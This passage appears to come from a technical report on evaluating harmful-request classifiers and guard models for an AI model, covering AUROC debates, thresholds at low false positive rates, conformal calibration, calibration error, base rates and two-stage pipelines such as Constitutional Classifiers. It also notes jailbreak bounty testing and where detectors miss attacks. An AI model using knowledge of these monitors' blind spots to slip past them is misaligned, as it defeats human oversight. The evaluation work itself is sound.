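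A is better if misses are worse than false alarms, and B is better if false alarms are worse. AUROC scores them equally because it weights the two errors differently for each classifier, even though how bad a missed bomb threat is doesn't depend on which classifier a team uses. A flags half of its items, and 75% of those are harmful, so half of A's weight goes to the case where a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss. The other half goes to the case where a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm. For B, a quarter of the weight goes to the case where a miss doesn't matter at all, and the rest goes to the case where a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm.

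Hand proposed a replacement, the H measure, which uses the same weights for every classifier. By default the weights are highest where the two mistakes are equally serious, a choice Hand admits is arbitrary. In an example with real bank customers, one model had a lower AUROC than another (0.567 against 0.591) but a higher H measure (0.038 against 0.035). Both models were barely better than chance and the gaps were small, so the example shows that the two measures can rank models differently, but not that they often do so for good classifiers.

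### The reply

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's algebra but reject the assumption that users choose the threshold that minimizes expected loss. They point out that many users don't know how to find that threshold, and that the best one for one dataset may not be best for the next.

They assume instead that the user picks a test item at random and takes its score as the threshold, whatever the costs are, and that all values of *c* are equally likely. If harmful and harmless items count equally, then

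expected cost = (1 − AUROC) / 2 + 1/4

Even a perfect ranking has an expected cost of 1/4, because a random threshold often separates the classes badly. But the assumptions about costs and thresholds are now the same for every classifier, so the incoherence Hand objected to disappears. Flach and colleagues also note that his objection never applied to AUROC as a measure of ranking.

Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure...*, grant that AUROC is coherent if a team will flag a fixed share of items, as in medical screening, but doesn't yet know the share. They object that using a random item's score as the threshold makes every share equally likely, so the team would have to believe it is as likely to flag almost all items as almost none. They conclude that AUROC is either incoherent or inappropriate, depending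 on how the user sets the threshold.

A later paper, *Notes on the H‐measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021), calls the derivation by Flach's team correct but adds another objection. If the threshold does not depend on the costs, only the average cost of each type of mistake matters, and one threshold is best for that average. Averaging over many thresholds is then hard to justify.

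Both sides are right about the mathematics. Hand showed that AUROC does not compare misclassification costs fairly for a team that will choose its threshold to minimise them. Flach and colleagues showed that this unfairness comes from how the team chooses the threshold, not from AUROC itself. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) later extended the idea to other measures and recommended choosing a measure based on how the user will set the threshold.

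Safety teams rarely set a threshold by picking a request at random and using its score, which is the practice that would justify AUROC as a measure of the loss from classification errors. Ten reviewers can handle at most 0.2% of the assistant's requests, so the classifier can't flag more than that. A threshold set at a random request's score would stay within that limit only 0.2% of the time, so the team could use almost none of the thresholds that AUROC averages over.

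## Choosing a threshold and reading scores as probabilities

A team with ten reviewers can check only a limited number of flagged items, so it needs a threshold with a low false positive rate. At that rate, two classifiers with the same AUROC can have very different recall.

### One AUROC, three recalls

Take three imaginary classifiers, each with an AUROC of 0.95. Their harmless scores all follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their harmful scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation *s* of 0.5, 1 and 2 respectively. The recall at a false positive rate of 1% takes three steps to work out:

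1. Find the mean of the harmful scores. AUROC is Φ(mean / √(1 + s²)), and Φ(1.645) = 0.95, so the mean is 1.645 × √(1 + s²).
2. Find the threshold. One percent of the harmless scores lie above 2.326.
3. Find the share of harmful scores above the threshold, which is Φ((mean − 2.326) / s).

With *s* = 0.5, the mean is 1.839 and the recall is Φ(−0.97), or 16%. The table repeats the calculation for the other two classifiers and for other false positive rates:

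| Spread of harmful scores (s) | Mean | Recall at 0.1% | Recall at 1% | Recall at 5% | Recall at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.84 | 0.6% | 16% | 65% | 98% |
| 1 | 2.33 | 22% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
| 2 | 3.68 | 62% | 75% | 85% | 92% |

At the 1% setting, each classifier would raise 9,990 false alarms a day on the assistant's traffic. The first would catch about 165 of the 1,000 harmful requests and the third about 750. At the 20% setting, the first would catch more than the third. Their AUROCs are equal, so a curve that is lower in one place must be higher somewhere else. A wide spread helps here because the pipeline acts on the highest scores, whereas it hurt Bhatti and Vaddina's router, which acted on the lowest.

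### Gaps that researchers have measured

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, built probes for 12 small language models from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts each. The study compared three ways of fitting a probe to labelled examples. The last column below is not from the study. It gives the recall that two bell curves of equal spread would have at the same AUROC:

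| Way of fitting the probe | Mean AUROC | Mean recall at 1% | Recall with equal bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction that ranks the examples best | 0.982 | 0.797 | 0.74 |
| Difference between the two class averages | 0.975 | 0.706 | 0.67 |
| Angle from a fitted direction | 0.962 | 0.607 | 0.57 |

Even among probes with an AUROC above 0.96, recall varied by up to 0.34 from one language model to another. Llorente-Saguer points out that the recall gap between the first two methods is more than ten times the AUROC gap, and recommends routinely reporting recall at a low false positive rate. I agree with the recommendation, but the last column suggests that most of this gap arises because AUROC compresses large differences into its last few hundredths, not because of the shape of the scores. The effect of shape is clearer for a 9-billion-parameter guard model in the same study, which had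 an AUROC of 0.94 and a recall of 0.30, where equal bell curves would give a recall of 0.45.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, provide a cleaner case. They tested detectors that learn only from safe texts and flag whatever looks unusual. These are four of the results for the model Ministral 8B, averaged over three kinds of harmful text:

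| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.829 | 0.694 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.892 | 0.458 |
| LearnedMask-LoRA | 0.896 | 0.685 |
| FreqMask-KM | 0.914 | 0.675 |

Mahalanobis distance is a standard measure of how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points. LearnedMask-LoRA, one of the study's own methods, has almost the same AUROC as Mahalanobis distance but catches 50% more harmful texts. The one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the safe examples, has the lowest AUROC of the four but the highest recall, so a team that picked a detector for Ministral by AUROC would have ranked it last. It still isn't a good general choice, because its recall on Llama 3 was only 0.185.

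In an extreme case, a classifier gives nearly every input one of two scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared a fast guard, ResponseGuard, with one that writes out its reasoning before the verdict. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one, and at a false positive rate of 1% it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

Tied scores would explain this. Suppose a guard gives a score of 1 to 80% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless ones. No threshold can separate texts with the same score. To flag only 1% of the harmless texts, the pipeline would have to flag a random tenth of the texts tied at 1, and recall would fall from 80% to 8%.

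Averaging several runs can break ties between scores. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o for the probability that an email was phishing, with some randomness in its answers. Averaging three answers instead of using one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105. At a target false positive rate of 1%, recall rose from 0.285 to 0.732. Averaging would probably help the reasoning guard less, because when Na had it repeat its reasoning, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text changed.

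### Figures for the strict end of the curve

Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the simplest figure to report and is directly relevant to the team's question, but it depends on very few test items. With 1,000 harmless test items, a limit of 1% puts the threshold at the tenth-highest harmless score. A few unusual texts therefore set the threshold, and a fresh sample would contain different ones. The true false positive rate at such a threshold could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. For the imaginary classifier with equal spreads, recall would then range from about 40% to 58%, even if the team had unlimited harmful test items.

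Partial AUROC reduces this noise by measuring the area under only part of the curve, for example between false positive rates of 0% and 10%. Dividing that area by the width of the range gives the average recall over it. But rates below 1% make up only a tenth of this range, so the average mostly reflects thresholds that a team needing a rate below 1% would never use.

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, dealt with this by spacing the false positive rates logarithmically. They were comparing cheap detectors for prompts about biological weapons at Anthropic, and used rates from 0.1% to 10%. On a logarithmic scale, the stretch from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the stretch from 1% to 10%, so each gets half the weight:

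log-spaced AUROC = average recall over log₁₀(false positive rate), from −3 to −1

They gave two reasons for the choice. Performance at low false positive rates determines whether a classifier is fit for production, and ordinary AUROC isn't a reliable measure of it. Recall at a single rate was too noisy. The three imaginary classifiers show how the figures differ:

| Spread of harmful scores | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Partial AUROC, 0% to 10%, as average recall | Log-spaced AUROC, 0.1% to 10% |
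|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.75 |

A false-positive range of 0.1% to 10% can suit a product that tolerates far fewer false alarms if the test set is harder than real use. Anthropic's harmless test prompts included many that looked dangerous, and Cunningham and colleagues expected much lower false-positive rates on ordinary traffic. The right range depends on the test set as well as the product, so two log-spaced AUROCs are comparable only if they use the same range and test set.

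### Setting the threshold from the costs

None of these figures picks a threshold. For that, the team has to decide how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Let *w* be the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss, so *w* = 0.01 means that one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms. The cheapest policy, as in Hand's argument, is to flag an item when its probability of harm *p* exceeds a false alarm's share of the combined cost. In terms of *w*, this means that *p* must be greater than *w* × (1 − *p*), or

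p > w / (1 + w)

Medical researchers use the same trade-off to compare diagnostic tests. They call the result net benefit:

net benefit = (harmful items flagged − w × harmless items flagged) / all items

A pipeline that flags nothing has a net benefit of zero, so a classifier with a negative net benefit is worse than having none. The table works this out for the assistant. It assumes bell-shaped scores of equal spread and a classifier with 90% recall at a 1% false positive rate. To keep the numbers readable, it multiplies net benefit by the 1,000,000 requests, which gives a daily total in units of harmful requests caught:

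| False positive rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | If a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms | 100 false alarms | 1,000 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 698 | 999 | **598** | 688 | 697 |
| 0.3% | 805 | 2,997 | 505 | 775 | 802 |
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | −99 | **800** | 890 |
| 5% | 975 | 49,950 | −4,020 | 476 | **925** |

(Bold marks the best of the four thresholds in each column.) At *w* = 0.01, lowering the threshold further is worthwhile as long as it adds fewer than 100 false alarms for each additional harmful request caught.

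Teams can rarely put an exact figure on *w*, but a rough estimate is often enough. A team that is sure only that a miss is between 100 and 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm could choose the 1% threshold and stay close to the best result in both columns. Researchers at Google set thresholds for probes on Gemini using a weighted sum of error rates, which also requires someone to write down the weights. Net benefit doesn't account for a fixed number of reviewers, though. A team with only ten can't use the 1% threshold, however bad a miss is.

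The cost of a false alarm also depends on what a flag sets in motion. Cunningham and colleagues tested pipelines in which a cheap classifier passes suspicious prompts to an expensive one. With *f* for the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on, the computing cost is

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

In their illustrative figures, a probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the main model, and the second classifier uses as much as the main model. If the probe passes 5% of harmless prompts to the second classifier, checking harmless prompts takes an average of 5.1% of the main model's computation. A false alarm at the first stage only adds computing time, but a harmful prompt that the probe misses never reaches the second stage, so the first threshold should be low. The imaginary classifier with the narrow spread, which was useless at 1%, would be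 the best of the three for a first stage that passes on 20%.

The right threshold also depends on how often the pipeline applies it. ResponseGuard can check an answer after every sentence and stop the model at the first score above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished but interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones. Each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a guard has a 1% false positive rate per check and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-sentence answers. A team that checks this way should set the threshold using the highest score in each whole answer.

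### Conformal thresholds

Once the team has chosen a limit on false positives, it needs a threshold that will respect the limit on new traffic. Conformal calibration is a way to find one that makes no assumption about the shape of the scores. Bista and colleagues applied it to email filters, in four steps:

1. Freeze the classifier, including its prompt.
2. Score a fresh set of *n* items known to be harmless.
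3. For each new item, count how many of the *n* harmless items scored at least as high. Add 1, and divide by *n* + 1. The result is the item's p-value.
4. Flag the item if its p-value is at or below the limit.

The rule compares a new email's score with the scores of 2,000 legitimate emails. With a limit of 1%, it flags the new email if no more than 19 of the 2,000 scored at least as high, since (1 + 19) / 2,001 is just under 1%.

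The rule works because a new legitimate email, if it is the same sort of email as the other 2,000, is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top 20 is therefore 20 / 2,001. The added 1 counts the new email itself. Tied scores can only make the rule stricter. With *n* harmless items, the smallest possible p-value is 1 / (*n* + 1), so a rule with a limit of 0.1% can never flag anything unless *n* is at least 999.

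The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. With 2,000 items and a 1% limit, the false positive rate of one particular threshold will usually be between about 0.6% and 1.5%. Bista and colleagues tested smaller sets by drawing samples from their 2,000 emails. For a fine-tuned BERT classifier, the false positive rate had a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails and 0.2 with 1,000. They report no variation with 2,000, but only because every sample of that size was the full set.

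The p-value is easy to misread. It describes how unusual the item's score would be for a harmless item, so a p-value of 0.01 doesn't mean a 99% chance of harm. The method also makes no promise about recall. The table gives the results for two classifiers that the researchers prompted and one that they fine-tuned, with a 1% limit:

| Classifier | Ordinary threshold: false positive rate | Recall | Conformal threshold: false positive rate | Recall |
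|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |

Claude produced only 11 distinct scores and GPT-4o 10, while BERT produced 1,176. With so few scores, the false positive rate changes in jumps as the threshold moves. GPT-4o's rate jumped from 0.1% to 1.5%, so the conformal rule had to be set at 0.1%, which cut recall by a third. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o for this use.

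The comparison probably makes ordinary thresholds look worse than they are. The team set those thresholds on a separate sample with 1,705 legitimate emails, where a false positive rate of 4% would have meant about 68 false alarms instead of the permitted 17. Enforcing the limit on that sample would almost certainly have meant using the next stricter score. The ordinary method probably took the score at the right percentile and flagged every email tied with it. A simple check could have prevented this without conformal calibration, whose advantage is a guarantee that holds for small samples.

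The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling new harmless items together with the calibration items would make no statistical difference. When Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from one collection and tested it on another, the false positive rate was 2.1%, above the 1% limit. If the two populations differ by ε in total variation distance (the largest gap between their probabilities for any one event), the rate can be as high as the limit plus ε, so a difference of 2% could raise a 1% rate to 3%.

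### When a score of 0.9 means 90%

Neither a conformal threshold nor one chosen on labelled data requires the scores to be probabilities. But if the team applies the net benefit rule directly, by flagging every item whose predicted probability of harm exceeds *w* / (1 + *w*), the classifier must be calibrated. For example, about 90% of the items with a score of 0.9 should be harmful.

The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the items into bins by score, often ten of equal width. In each bin, the gap is the difference between the average score and the share of items that are harmful. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

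ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |average score − share harmful|

Some papers instead compare the classifier's confidence in its verdict with the share of verdicts that are right. Suppose a classifier scores 100 texts, and only three scores occur:

| Score | Texts | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
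| 0.9 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

ECE = 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.13

The classifier overstates the danger in every bin. Replacing the three scores with 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70 would remove the error entirely, but the texts would stay in the same order, so AUROC wouldn't change. A lazier repair is to give every text a score of 0.23, the overall share of harmful texts. That also brings ECE to zero, and it makes the classifier worthless:

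| Scores | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.85 | 0.140 |
| 0.05, 0.30 and 0.70 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.113 |
| 0.23 for every text | 0 | 0.50 | 0.177 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the truth, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0, so lower is better. It complements ECE because it penalises both inaccurate probabilities and scores that don't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A classifier can achieve a low ECE by giving every request the same score, equal to the overall rate of harm, and this shortcut is especially tempting when harm is rare. If 1 in 1,000 of the assistant's requests were harmful, a classifier that scored them all 0.001 would have an ECE of zero.

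Several guard models tested in 2026 rank well and state poor probabilities. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested the smallest Qwen3Guard on three sets of prompts:

| Test set | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix (harmful requests) | 0.950 | 0.085 |
| Aegis (harmful requests) | 0.929 | 0.277 |
| S-Labs (prompt injections) | 0.968 | 0.474 |

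The guard ranked prompts most accurately on the S-Labs set, even though its probabilities were least accurate there. Half of the prompts were attacks, but nearly all of these scored low. At a threshold of 0.15, the pipeline would have let through every harmless prompt, and 47.8% of the prompts it let through would have been attacks, which implies a recall of about 8%. With a threshold chosen on labelled examples, the same scores gave a recall of about 85% and a false positive rate of 7%.

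The poor calibration may come partly from how the researchers calculated the scores, not just from the model. They used only the probability of the word "Unsafe", so any probability that Qwen3Guard gave to its third label, "Controversial", counted towards safety.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with other data in *Safety Reconstructed*. Their guard, LLaDA-Guard, estimates how likely a text would be if it were safe and if it were unsafe, then compares the two. Qwen3Guard ranked texts slightly better, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1% for its largest version against 92.7% for LLaDA-Guard. But it was less well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.138 against 0.088, and made more mistakes with a confidence above 90%. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, LLaDA-Guard had the better average F1 score, 84.9% against 82.8%. Lek and colleagues defend the fixed threshold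 by arguing that a team often doesn't know the mix of traffic in advance. If a team can tune the threshold, LLaDA-Guard's F1 advantage might shrink or disappear.

Poor calibration is often easy to fix on familiar data. Temperature scaling reduced ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%. This method divides every logit by one number, the temperature, chosen on labelled examples. With a temperature of 2, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and the probability falls from 0.98 to 0.88. The scores stay in the same order, so temperature scaling can't improve AUROC or separate tied scores.

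Improvements that come from ranking are sometimes attributed to good calibration. When ResponseGuard declined to judge the half of cases it was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. Na attributes this to calibration, but choosing the least confident half requires only the order of the confidences. Temperature scaling can change calibration, but it would have left the same cases in that half.

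Calibration is also harder to carry over to new data than ranking is. In *CorrectGuard*, Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) trained models to predict whether a guard's verdict was right, then tested them on datasets not used in training. The predictions still ranked the verdicts to some extent, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.78, but even the best ECE was 0.206. *CorrectGuard* advises against reading the probabilities as estimates of a guard's accuracy in production. A change in the proportion of harmful items alone is enough to make the probabilities wrong. If a score of 0.9 is accurate when half the items are harmful, the same score on the assistant's traffic means about a 0.9% chance that the item is harmful.

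Messoudi and Mansar measured what happens when a pipeline treats scores as calibrated probabilities. They set a limit on the share of harmful items among those the pipeline allows. With perfect calibration, a threshold equal to the limit would be safe, because every allowed item would have a probability of harm below it. They tested 47 model-dataset combinations at six limits from 5% to 50%. The pipeline exceeded the limit in 42% of the cases where it allowed anything, once by 73 percentage points.

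They compared this with Learn Then Test, a method that uses labelled calibration data and whose guarantee applies to the particular threshold it picks. It tests thresholds in a fixed order, calculating for each the probability of seeing so few harmful items among the allowed calibration items if the true harmful share were at the limit. A threshold passes if that probability is 10% or less. The method stops at the first failure and uses the most permissive threshold that passed.

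These thresholds exceeded the limit in only 7.8% of cases. However, the method found no acceptable threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, where a pipeline would have to block everything. The 7.8% is low partly because the method sets no threshold in the hard cases. The type of limit also matters when harm is rare. Only 0.1% of the assistant's requests are harmful, so a pipeline that allowed all of them would easily meet a 5% limit.

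### Resetting the threshold when the classifier changes

A threshold chosen for one classifier may not suit another, because the two can use the score scale differently. Talukder and Haque (2026), in *When to Assist and What to Suggest*, studied six models that decide when an assistant should interrupt a conversation with a hint. This isn't a safety task, but the thresholds work the same way. The threshold that kept false alarms at 2% varied more than threefold across the six models, and one model lost 28 points of F1 when it used another's threshold. The model that ranked best was also the worst calibrated, so a better AUROC didn't mean that the old threshold would still fit.

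The same applies to smaller changes. Scores can shift with a new prompt, a different formula for turning token probabilities into a score, or averaging over three runs instead of one. For a probe, an update to the underlying language model also counts as a change, even if the probe itself stays the same. Such an update raised the false positive rate of Shire and Kim's probes to 15%. After any such change, Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new classifier, collecting fresh harmless examples, scoring them, and setting the threshold before deployment, in that order. This takes little work because it requires only harmless examples, which are plentiful.

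Resetting the threshold can bring the false positive rate back to its limit, but it can't improve how the classifier ranks inputs. Llorente-Saguer fitted a probe to the base version of Gemma 3 and applied it to the instruction-tuned version. AUROC was still 0.922, but with the threshold reset to a 1% false positive rate, recall was 17.5%, compared with 75.1% for a probe fitted to the instruction-tuned version. After a change like this to the model, the team has to retrain the probe before setting the threshold.

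## Base rates and the mix of harmless traffic

A threshold that keeps the false positive rate at 1% can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful traffic is rare enough. The false positive rate depends on what the harmless traffic consists of.

### From error rates to precision

Let *h* be the base rate. The harmful items that a classifier flags make up *h* × recall of all traffic, and the harmless items it flags make up (1 − *h*) × false positive rate. So

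precision = h × recall / (h × recall + (1 − h) × false positive rate)

For the assistant, 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate give 900 / (900 + 9,990), or 8.3%. The same relation is easier to use as odds:

harmful flags / harmless flags = (recall / false positive rate) × h / (1 − h)

Recall divided by the false positive rate is 90 here, so a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90. The assistant receives one harmful request for every 999 harmless ones, so the ratio of harmful to harmless requests among those flagged is 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11. On a balanced test set, the ratio is 1 to 1 before flagging and 90 to 1 among flagged requests, so the same classifier has a precision of 98.9%.

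| Base rate | Precision at a 1% false positive rate | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 90.9% | 99.0% |
| 1% | 47.6% | 90.1% |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 47.4% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

Recall is 90% unless stated otherwise. Raising it to 100% at a 1% false positive rate would increase precision on the assistant's traffic only from 8.3% to 9.1%. When harm is rare, about half the flags are correct if the false positive rate equals recall × base rate, which is 0.09% for the assistant at 90% recall.

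*HALLMARK* (2026) applies this arithmetic to language models used to detect fabricated references in research papers. At a base rate of 2%, GPT-5.1 had a precision of 4.0%, so its flag only doubled the odds that a reference was fake. Two DeepSeek models caught at least 89% of the fakes, but their precision was below 3%. The odds formula implies that they flagged more than half of the genuine references.

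*HALLMARK* points out that the ranking of tools by precision is the same at every base rate, because recall and the false positive rate don't change. But the best tool to use can still depend on the base rate. Suppose tool A has 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, tool B has 50% and 1%, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. B has the higher precision at every base rate. But if half the items are harmful, A makes 1,000 mistakes per 10,000 items and B makes 2,550. If 1% are harmful, A still makes 1,000 and B makes 149.

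Uncertainty in the false positive rate also makes precision uncertain. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict from an agent's early steps that it will later act unethically. It recalculates precision for a base rate of 8%, roughly the share of malicious queries in public chat datasets. GPT-5.4's precision is 100% at that rate, though it misses 31% of the bad cases. The benchmark has 1,000 paired trajectories, so about 500 should be ethical. With no false alarms among 500, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6% on the false positive rate. At a base rate of 0.1%, precision could then be as low as 10%.

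### Blocking and human review

For a user whose requests the pipeline blocks, the false positive rate matters more than precision. At a rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests a week has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. At 0.1%, the chance is 10%. Precision matters more when a flag has consequences for the sender. If the pipeline suspended an account after a single flag, about 11 in 12 suspensions would result from false alarms.

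Anthropic's early work on jailbreak defences shows that a robust classifier can refuse a large share of requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, offered outside testers up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of testing, no report succeeded on all ten. But that prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. At that rate, the assistant would refuse 440,000 requests a day. A later version with the same rules refused about 1.74% and resisted a sample of the testers' attacks even better, though nobody had designed attacks specifically against it.

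When people review the flags, lower precision means more reviewers are needed to find the same number of harmful requests. If each reviewer can check 200 flags a day, the assistant's 10,890 daily flags need about 55 reviewers, and each finds around 17 harmful requests a day. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten reviewers can handle the flags, and each finds about 90.

Reviewers also make mistakes, and the precision formula applies to their decisions, with the share of flags that are harmful as the base rate. Suppose they recognise 95% of the harmful requests among the 10,890 flags and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless ones. They will confirm 855 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones, for a precision of 63%.

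Running the same classifier only where harm is more common produces fewer false alarms. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests limiting checks to high-value decision points, such as large money transfers. More false alarms may also be acceptable when an alarm leads to calling a customer back before such a transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

### A cheap first stage

A pipeline can also raise the base rate by putting a cheap classifier in front of an expensive one. Suppose the cheap classifier catches 98% of harmful requests and passes on 5% of harmless ones, and the expensive classifier then works at 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate:

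| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Passed on by the cheap classifier | 980 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged by the expensive classifier | 882 | 500 | 64% |

The first classifier's precision of 1.9% would be unacceptable for blocking, but here a false alarm only uses some extra computation. The 1% false-positive rate in the last step is the weak point of this calculation, because the harmless requests that reach the second classifier are those the first one already flagged as suspicious. If the second classifier wrongly flags 10% of them, the pipeline raises 4,995 false alarms and its precision falls to 15%.

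It therefore helps if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the scores of a probe and a fine-tuned guard model were less correlated on jailbreak attempts than those of two guard models. When the probe passes an exchange on, the paper's final system takes a weighted average of the two logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the guard model.

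The researchers ran this system in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them, on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe forwarded about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. Per million requests, that is about 55,000 forwarded and 500 flagged.

The low pass-on rate accounts for most of the savings. In an earlier two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. Counting the second classifier's compute as 1, the total was 1/3 + 0.10 = 0.43. A probe uses almost no compute, so the new total is about 0.055, roughly an eighth as much, which matches the saving the researchers report.

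The 0.05% is a flag rate, and they report no labels for the flagged queries. It limits the false positive rate, because there can't be more false alarms than flags, but it doesn't determine precision. At that rate, a million queries produce 500 flags. Precision was then at most 2% if ten of the million queries really sought help with such weapons, and at most 80% if 400 did.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the headline comparison suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the 0.38% was an increase in refusals, about 19 extra in 5,000 conversations, from classifiers trained to detect only chemical weapons. In the newer paper's comparison of its own systems on production traffic, the previous generation refused 0.073% and the earlier two-stage version refused 0.036%. The final system used less compute than both and was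 harder to jailbreak, but it refused slightly more than the two-stage version it replaced.

### False positives by subject

The false positive rate is an average over all kinds of harmless text:

false positive rate = sum over kinds of text of (share of harmless traffic × false positive rate for that kind)

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers to detect chemical-weapons content. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from real users, they blocked another 3.4% beyond those the model itself refused. On production traffic overall, the increase was only 0.38%.

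Errors on a small group like this can barely change the average. If 1,000 of the assistant's 999,000 harmless requests are graduate-level chemistry questions, flagging 26% of them adds less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. But a chemist who asks ten such questions has about a 95% chance of at least one wrongful block, if the errors are independent. Larger classifiers generally had lower false positive rates on both sets of questions at the same level of robustness, so some of these errors probably come from the classifier's limited knowledge of chemistry.

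A test set with the wrong mix of prompts can make a classifier look much better or much worse than it is. Waibl and colleagues used only 300 harmless plain prompts, all chosen to be unambiguously benign. A guard that flagged none of them could still have a false positive rate of about 1% on similarly easy prompts, and a higher rate on harder ones. Hard test items make a classifier look worse. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes tests built around cases that its models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average production traffic.

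The mix also affects any threshold chosen from harmless examples. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) set thresholds for several jailbreak detectors so that each flagged 5% of 200 harmless prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. On real users' harmless prompts, one detector, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was monitoring. Chance variation in a sample of 200 could explain a true rate of up to about 8%, but not 11.6% or more. Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false positives better, but it also revealed kinds of jailbreak that a detector mostly missed despite a high AUROC.

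A team can use hard test items and still get a realistic overall rate if it measures each kind of text separately and weights the results by the traffic. Here is an invented example that borrows the two chemistry rates:

| Kind of harmless text | False positive rate | Share of test set | Share of traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 0.1% | 1/3 | 90% |
| Basic technical questions | 1.5% | 1/3 | 9.9% |
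| Graduate-level chemistry | 26% | 1/3 | 0.1% |
| Weighted average | | 9.2% | 0.26% |

The team can estimate the traffic shares by sorting a random sample of requests by subject, which is much easier than judging whether each request is harmful.

### Easy negatives and AUROC

AUROC is an average over harmless items too, because each one contributes the share of harmful items that outscore it. Suppose 90% of the harmless test items are easy, such as requests for recipes, and a harmful item outscores one of them with probability 0.999. For the other 10%, which are hard negatives, the probability is only 0.70. Then

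AUROC = 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.969

Adding more recipes would raise the figure further, without any change to the classifier:

| Share of easy items | 0% | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.700 | 0.850 | 0.969 | 0.996 |

AUROC doesn't depend on how many harmless items there are for each harmful one, but it does depend on which harmless items they are. A large share of easy items makes progress on the hard ones difficult to see. If a new version of the classifier raised AUROC on the hard harmless items from 0.70 to 0.80, overall AUROC would rise by 0.01 when 90% of the harmless items are easy and by 0.001 when 99% are.

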